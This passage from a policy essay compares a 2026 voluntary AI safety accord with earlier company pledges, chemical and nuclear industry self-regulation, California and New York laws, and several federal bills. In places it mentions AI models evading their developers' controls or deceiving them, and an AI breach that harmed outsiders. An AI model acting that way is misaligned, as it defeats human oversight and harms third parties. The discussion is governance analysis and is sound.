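| 50% | Nvidia | Salesforce |
| 47% | | Palantir |
| 43% | | Cohere |
| 40% | | Scale AI |
| 37% | | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 13% | | Apple |

The 16 companies average 53%. The five that later signed the accord average 71% and the other eleven average 45%, which is mildly encouraging for the accord. The sixth signatory, xAI, made no promises in 2023.

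The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where ten or eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir gets zero in one version and full marks in the other. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the risks on the White House's list, and only those two shared non-public information with the government. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, but their 92% average overstates their performance because half of them made no images or audio and got the points anyway.

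These scores measure published evidence, so a company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this got a zero, even though keeping quiet about security may be sensible. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, as Wang and her co-authors acknowledge. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, which doesn't help sales. This fits Wheeler's premise about interests, since the companies most reliably did what they had commercial reasons to do.

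Vague promises were also easy to keep. One was only to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for it because it works with child-protection groups. The researchers could hardly have refused, even though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### What the Seoul frameworks left out

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. The companies were to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the industry's most far-reaching promise on AI to that point, they pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

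By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document is about the easiest thing a company can promise.

The companies that did publish safety frameworks left themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

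The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored what companies promised in writing, not what they did. Their scores are useful for judging the accord because several of the criteria closely match its layers. On internal audit, none of the accord's six signatories scored above 25%, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero. On oversight by a board committee, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other four 10% or less. On external audit, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. The accord therefore calls for measures that these companies' own frameworks mostly lacked. That is a better argument for it than any its signatories made at the White House, and it qualifies the complaint that the accord only restates existing practice.

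The accord does less about the content of the checks. Anthropic scored 75% on external audit for promising roughly annual reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is much like the accord's test of whether controls work as intended. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and the accord doesn't require that either.

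### How companies rewrote their own rules

Companies can also change a voluntary policy after publishing it. Stelling and her co-authors found that two companies did this during their study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, its framework said only that xAI "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. xAI had also changed its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to a statement that it may do so.

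One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework was AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version replaced the number with "historical rates" and allowed the company to justify a release on the grounds that the model added little risk compared with competitors' models. The company also widened the framework in 2025 to cover manipulation and misalignment, so a reader who looked only at the list of risks would have seen an improvement, even though some of the criteria had become vaguer.

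GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found language comparing risk with competitors in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Each comparison can be reasonable, since holding back a model prevents little harm if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. But if each company allows itself to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, each can truthfully say that it added only a little risk, while after ten such releases the riskiest model is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as risky as at the start.

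The most important change was Anthropic's decision to drop its guarantee to pause, because that promise had been the clearest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 without that commitment on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the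 pace".

That may be true, and Stelling and her co-authors credit Anthropic with explaining itself at length, as xAI and Google DeepMind had not. But the explanation is a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises. Anthropic knew from the beginning that it had competitors. It concluded that a company can't keep a burdensome promise alone, and it was probably the signatory most committed to keeping one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described the same problem in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

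That month, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while Meta got a D+ and xAI an F. The institute campaigns for strong measures against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share its concerns. That is a reason to discount the grades somewhat, but the changes to the pledges are easier to check because the companies publish their policies.

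OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules by August, after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. Changing a threshold just as a model approaches it invites suspicion. However, the breach had shown that the old rules were inadequate, and OpenAI was also adding new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, a substantial amount for a company short of computing power.

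Some of the companies have behaved better than their weakened policies require. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause and OpenAI's decisions in September are evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. But both companies acted after embarrassing incidents and while the government was paying close attention, and each can resume whenever it likes. Under Anthropic's old policy, a pause would have ended only when the required safeguards were in place.

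AI companies keep making new voluntary promises, and these overlap so much that a company can usually point to one it is keeping. In November OpenAI and Anthropic signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). By 4 December the two companies, along with Google and Nvidia, had also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

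The accord's signatories kept a majority of their 2023 promises, at least on paper, and some have recently stopped launches that would have made them money, so Lina Khan's phrase "a proven failure" is too strong. But the companies were least reliable where a promise was expensive to keep or hard for outsiders to check, and the accord leaves those parts of oversight to them.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

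The AI schemes are only a few years old, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which began under similar circumstances, has run for decades. In December 1984 gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and companies feared harsh new laws. The American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988. As a condition of membership, companies had to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely.

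For more than a decade, each company assessed its own progress. The association had no outside inspectors and did not publicly name the companies that fell behind. It could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but members had little reason to take that threat seriously.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, to follow thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, some owned by members and some not. Because members tended to be larger, King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with the normal level for a plant of its size and line of business that year, counting more toxic chemicals more heavily.

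King and Lenox found no evidence that joining the scheme made companies improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation without doing the work. Good performers then gain less from their effort, because poor performers can use the same logo.

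Companies chose whether to join, so members might have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. In *Does Industry Self-regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this and reached a harsher conclusion. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program.

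The same two economists also found that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. The difference makes sense because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on people downwind. A code of practice can help a company do what is already in its interest, but it seems to do much less when the benefit goes to others. The Hugging Face breach was more like the pollution, since much of the harm fell on outsiders.

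### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry's scheme also began with an accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By the end of that year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The standard account, political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the industry.

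About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends around two weeks watching people work, reading records and interviewing managers. It judges the plant against INPO's own standards, which exceed the legal minimum, and rates it from 1 (the best) to 5. A utility can't exclude its control room from the visit.

The utilities' self-regulation relies heavily on peer pressure. At a closed annual meeting, their chief executives learn how the plants compare. Rees describes how uncomfortable this is for an executive whose plant is near the bottom, surrounded by people whose businesses he is endangering.

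A bad rating also costs money. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company they own, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law gives them a further stake in one another's safety. If an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own liability insurance covers, the operators of every other reactor must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

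INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can fine a utility or shut down its plant. That backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and soon afterwards both its president and its chief executive left, which years of peer pressure had not achieved. But the NRC had not acted on the plant's management problems until it heard about the sleeping operators, so the regulator also needed INPO's standards.

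American reactors produced less than 60% of their possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Some of the credit belongs to the NRC, which also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and INPO's share is hard to measure because no comparable group of American plants stayed outside it. INPO and the NRC also both missed a hole that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002. The evidence for INPO's success is therefore weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure on pollution, though most people who have studied INPO think it helped.

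### What separated the two, and where the accord stands

Both schemes followed a disaster, and both industries were afraid of new laws. Fear was enough to start a scheme but did not make Responsible Care work. The two differed in what happened to a member that did badly:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a member | The member | A team from INPO and other utilities | An auditor the member hires, and its own staff |
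| Standard | Common codes, which members applied themselves | Common standards and a rating | Each company's own |
| Who learns of a bad result | The member and, to a degree, the association | Other chief executives, the insurer, the regulator | The member's board committee |
| Cost of a bad result | Almost none | Embarrassment and higher premiums | None in the text |
| Government power behind it | None over the codes | The NRC can close the plant | None in the text |

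The accord improves on Responsible Care in the first row of the table, because an outside auditor is better than none, even if the company chooses and pays that auditor. It is weaker in the second row, because Responsible Care's members at least shared a set of codes. In the remaining rows, the accord looks more like the chemical scheme than the nuclear one.

The comparison with INPO makes one common objection to the accord, that companies need not publish their findings, seem less serious. INPO also keeps its ratings from the public, and it has argued that this leads utilities to speak more frankly. So a self-regulatory scheme can work without publishing its findings, provided that they reach people outside the company who can act on them. The accord does not require companies to share their findings with anyone.

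The Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign-policy institute, says the accord's success depends on "binding enforcement or federal oversight". The two older schemes support this but suggest that the kind of oversight matters. Chemical plants were under federal oversight throughout the 1990s, since the Environmental Protection Agency enforced the pollution laws. But the agency had no role in Responsible Care and couldn't punish a company that ignored the codes while staying within the law. The NRC, by contrast, could punish a utility for the same failings INPO had found. Federal oversight would help the accord only if the overseer could see what the auditors find and require a company to act on it. CAISI can test a model but can't require anything, so putting it in charge with its present powers would count as federal oversight but do little for safety.

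The "Super Intelligence Force" comes closer, because it has obtained dated pledges from all six companies and the administration showed in June that it can take a model off the market. That power is almost as drastic as the NRC's power to shut down a reactor. But no published standard sets out what would lead to a ban on an AI model or end one, whereas Philadelphia Electric knew which rules it had to satisfy to reopen Peach Bottom.

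The AI companies could build some of the missing parts themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, a small version of an INPO visit. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could make such checks routine. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks about that body to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, so the companies were considering it before the alarm of September. They could also agree to share their auditors' reports with one another, or set up a mutual insurer that charges more for weak controls.

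AI developers would find this harder than the utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so their engineers could visit another company's plant without spying on a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. They also share less of the risk. An AI disaster might lead to strict laws for all of them, but the class action over the Hugging Face breach names only OpenAI, and no law requires its rivals to contribute to the damages.

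Government could make up for some of this by rewarding companies that join a strict scheme, for example with a safe harbor. Under a safe harbor, a company that follows an approved scheme is treated as complying with the law. BBB National Programs points out that Trump's June order on testing includes no safe harbor and does nothing to encourage independent self-regulation. The accord doesn't offer a safe harbor either, and couldn't without a law for the companies to comply with.

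## Enforceable oversight and the bills in Congress

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked the leaders of seven large democracies for common rules. A company that sells the same model everywhere would rather not follow different rules in each country, and Dario Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Sam Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

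Wheeler's article on this offer, which Brookings published on 1 July, gives a fairly clear idea of what he would consider enough. He called the proposal self-serving but advised the G7 to accept it with two changes. Government and civil society would have to join the companies in writing the standards, and the result would have to be enforceable, because otherwise it is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

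Wheeler's examples in the Brookings article are mostly about competition, such as giving outside developers access to computing power and auditing how companies treat those who depend on them. He doesn't discuss tests for hacking or biological weapons. Applying his two conditions to frontier safety therefore extends the article, though it fits his complaint about the accord.

Wheeler takes his models of enforcement from finance. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. Foreign banks then treat business with those countries as risky, so a listed government has a strong reason to change its laws. His other model is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum levels of capital for banks. (He writes that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis, but central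 bankers founded it in 1974. The stricter Basel III rules came after the crisis.)

The Basel Committee can't give banks orders, so its standards bind them only if national regulators adopt them as rules, which they don't always do. American regulators proposed adopting the last part of Basel III in 2023, but the banks campaigned against it, and more than two years later it still wasn't in force. An international AI standard would have the same weakness, so it would need an American law behind it to bind the accord's signatories.

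### From a draft standard to a penalty

Electrical codes, which Wheeler mentions as a familiar product of standard-setting, show how such a system can work. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, revises the National Electrical Code every three years through committees that include manufacturers, electricians, insurers and inspectors. The code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. Local inspectors then check the wiring in new houses and can refuse to approve it.

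An AI standard could follow the same path. Take Birch, the invented signatory that tests one of its six models and aims for safeguards that stop 80 of 100 attempts at misuse:

1. A committee drafts the standard. The companies have a third of the votes, and government agencies and civil society groups have the rest. They define a frontier model by what it can do, require tests before anyone uses it (including the developer's own staff), and set the pass mark at 95 of 100.
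2. A federal agency, acting under a law that Congress has passed, makes the standard binding.
3. An examiner whom Birch did not choose tests its models. Three of the six meet the definition. On the most capable one, the safeguards stop 83 attempts.
4. The examiner reports to the agency as well as to Birch's board.
5. The agency gives Birch 60 days to reach 95. If Birch misses the deadline, the agency fines it or orders it to take the model off the market, and Birch can appeal to a court.
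6. The committee revises the definition and the pass mark every year.

Under the accord, the same 83 counted as a success because Birch had aimed for 80. Common standards would not guarantee a better result, because if the companies held most of the votes, they could set the pass mark at 80. The size of the penalty also matters. If the model earns Birch $5 million a day and the maximum fine is $1 million, Birch loses less by paying the fine than by pausing sales for one day.

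### Who would write the standards

Other critics of the companies want them further from the drafting than Wheeler does. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further (ARI, 2026). The signatories described these demands as the least they would accept. They included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which rarely campaign together.

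Hassabis published a more detailed version of his proposal on 14 July. His Frontier AI Standards Body would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of stockbrokers. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported within three days that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

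That later condition separates Hassabis's plan from the accord, because a company that can't sell an untested model has to accept the body's decisions. Hassabis sets no date for the change, saying only that the process should have proven itself first, and the companies would have an interest in a long trial period.

*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a license for every frontier model. Approved independent auditors would examine each model against standards that a neutral technical agency sets with advice from industry, academics and civil society. The audits would at first cover only hacking, biological risks and loss of control. A serious breach could bring criminal as well as civil penalties.

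*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) gives government a larger role. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would jointly define hazard levels for AI, like the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Each level would have required safeguards, and the agencies would have six months to publish the scale. Examiners stationed inside the companies would check compliance, as federal examiners do at large banks. This may be the most direct answer to Wheeler's objection, because a company could no longer decide for itself how dangerous its model is or how much protection is enough.

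### What California and New York already require

The signatories are less free than the accord alone would leave them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Nvidia easily passes the revenue test but falls under the law only if it has also trained a model that large. A large developer must:

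- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it protects its model weights, and then follow that framework
- publish a justification within 30 days if it makes a material change to the framework
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
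- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

These requirements restrict the companies' freedom over scope. The law lists the catastrophic risks that a framework must address, and it covers internal use, which the accord leaves open to interpretation. The law restricts their freedom over scale much less, because each developer still chooses its own thresholds, tests and pass marks, and no outsider has to approve them. Birch could comply by publishing its target of 80 attempts in 100 and meeting it.

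A dispute in February 2026 showed that enforcing SB 53 can depend on how a company words its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined advanced hacking ability with the ability to act independently for long periods. To decide who was right, California would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

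SB 53's incident rule also has a gap. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only when the circumstances show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the breach.

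New York's RAISE Act is similar, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 the signatories are still preparing for it.

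AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with one in Illinois because all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Beier and MacCarthy, Illinois enacted the first requirement for annual third-party audits of large AI models, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. These two signatories of the accord had therefore already accepted outside audits as a legal duty, which makes the accord's voluntary audit look less like a concession.

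How strict the state laws are in practice depends partly on the officials who apply them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### How the federal bills changed during 2026

Congress spent much of the year arguing over whether a federal AI law should override state ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have required outside audits but blocked state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

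On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that vary by the developer's size. The bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

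Senators were also negotiating an AI bill. Stan (2026) described a draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill. On the morning of 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the November election.

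On the day the accord was signed, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory safety reviews, by unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner promised to continue. Because one objection was enough to block the bill, its failure is little indication of how many senators supported it. But the failure left the accord as the only new federal measure on frontier safety.

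Anthropic was circulating a proposal, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

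The word "imminent" matters most there. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within the next few years. The expected toll is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths, twice the number in the draft. But a company could argue that the danger isn't imminent because nobody is known to be planning an attack. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

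### The three bills of December

By early December there were three more ambitious proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

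The SAFE AI Act comes from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy gave a milder reason, that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

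*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, which is a striking change from the drafts of June, July and September. The table compares the bills with the accord and the two state laws.

| | Who sets the scope and pass mark | Who checks | What a breach can cost | Status in early December 2026 |
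|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | Each company | An auditor the company hires | Nothing in the text | Signed 29 September |
| SB 53 | The state names the risks, the company sets the pass mark | The company, which reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Much as in California | The company, which reports to a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
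| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | The government can block a dangerous model | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator, through its approvals | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties, a blocked release, liability for harm | Discussion draft |

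Of the three, the revised FRONTIER Act does the least to address Wheeler's complaint. It would require outside checks but set no binding standards, so Birch could keep its pass mark of 80 until the regulator judged its model dangerous enough to block. The power to block would help in extreme cases, but it wouldn't set a standard for how thoroughly Birch must test in other cases.

The MONITOR Act would make approval a condition of release, so the regulator rather than the company would decide what is "good enough." Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. A statute could add the application process and known criteria that this practice lacks.

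The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would have government evaluators test models against government standards before internal as well as external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach more directly than the computer crime statute used in the current class action. Unlike the accord, the bill would let CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

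None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires and must be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which should help, but Trump could veto a bill. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

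### Whether law can keep up

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the main requirements would begin in December 2028, and the regulator would apply them to models that nobody had designed when Congress voted. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. But the Commerce secretary would have emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

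Wheeler would address the problem of speed by keeping technical details out of the statute. Congress would decide who sets the standards, who checks compliance and what happens after a failure, and the regulator would update the tests. That works only if the regulator has staff who understand the models. Nguyen and his co-authors point out that this expertise is now concentrated in the companies. They want the government to offer scholarships in exchange for public service, and stable careers in evaluation.

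To guard against delay, Beier and MacCarthy would instead treat a submitted audit as approved after a set time unless the government objected, as happens with proposed mergers under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. This protects companies from an agency that never answers. But an agency with too few staff would approve dangerous models by default, so the deadline should depend on whether the regulator got the access it asked for.

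Even a well-staffed regulator would have to use tests that are far from settled. Nguyen and his co-authors note that models become too capable for existing benchmarks, that results often lack a measure of uncertainty, and that a certified system may have changed a month later. They recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously instead of relying on a single test result, and stating plainly that early judgments are provisional. However, a certified process can still set a low pass mark.

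### Where to draw the line

A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers. Beier and MacCarthy call thresholds based purely on computing power arbitrary, citing the EU's AI Act and parts of Biden's executive order as examples. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while the threshold in Biden's order and SB 53 is 10²⁶, although models don't change in any particular way between those two levels.

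A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Suppose developers need a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

One advantage of using computing power is that a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts, but learns what the model can do only later. A sensible law could use computing power to decide which models need an initial review, then use the results to decide what safeguards they need. Regulators in other fields already work this way. A tax authority, for example, may audit every return above a certain income without assuming that all those filers cheated.

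Hacking is the easiest ability to use as a threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in June that whether a software flaw exists and whether a model can exploit it are both yes-or-no questions. The center conceded that approving models the way medicines are approved is harder, because a drug has a fixed formula while a model's behavior depends on later training, its users and the systems it connects to. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are even more disputed. Even with hacking, someone has to decide how many successful break-ins are too many, and a model may fail a test only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

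### Regulators under the companies' influence

Regulators sometimes end up serving the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Frontier AI seems especially exposed because its few developers are rich and employ most of the people who understand the subject. Industry funding adds to the risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Nguyen and his co-authors see this as the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators, which Anthropic's draft would have allowed.

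FINRA's partial remedy is a board with more public members than industry ones, though critics worry that some of the public members drift toward the industry's view. Nguyen and his co-authors would instead limit what AI companies pay for. The companies would fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of standards, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit to providing funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in multiyear agreements, so they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result.

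These measures would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it, since evaluators might still hope to work for one of them. But the risk of capture is a weak argument for preferring the accord, because the accord already lets the companies write the standards and choose their examiners. A captured regulator would probably give similar results at greater expense, and the real danger is that the public would trust those results more.

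### A president with the power to block models

The government could also use its power to stop a dangerous model to punish a company. Beier and MacCarthy describe the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June as a "kill switch". The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk gives companies another reason to worry.

However, the administration already has these powers without any AI law. A statute could make their use more predictable by requiring written reasons, evidence from an examiner, a time limit and a quick appeal to a court. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" along with strong oversight. Beier and MacCarthy add the condition that Congress must also bind export controls to the same standards. Otherwise a president who couldn't satisfy the new law's requirements would use the older export control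 power instead.

This bears on the dispute over Anthropic's draft, because a demanding standard for blocking a model protects a company that wants to sell a dangerous model as much as one targeted by a vindictive president. A lower standard of proof for a short emergency halt and a higher one for a long halt would guard against both abuse by a president and the sale of dangerous models better than a single threshold. For instance, the government could stop a model for two weeks on reasonable suspicion but would have to convince a judge to keep it off the market longer.

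### The cost in the race with China

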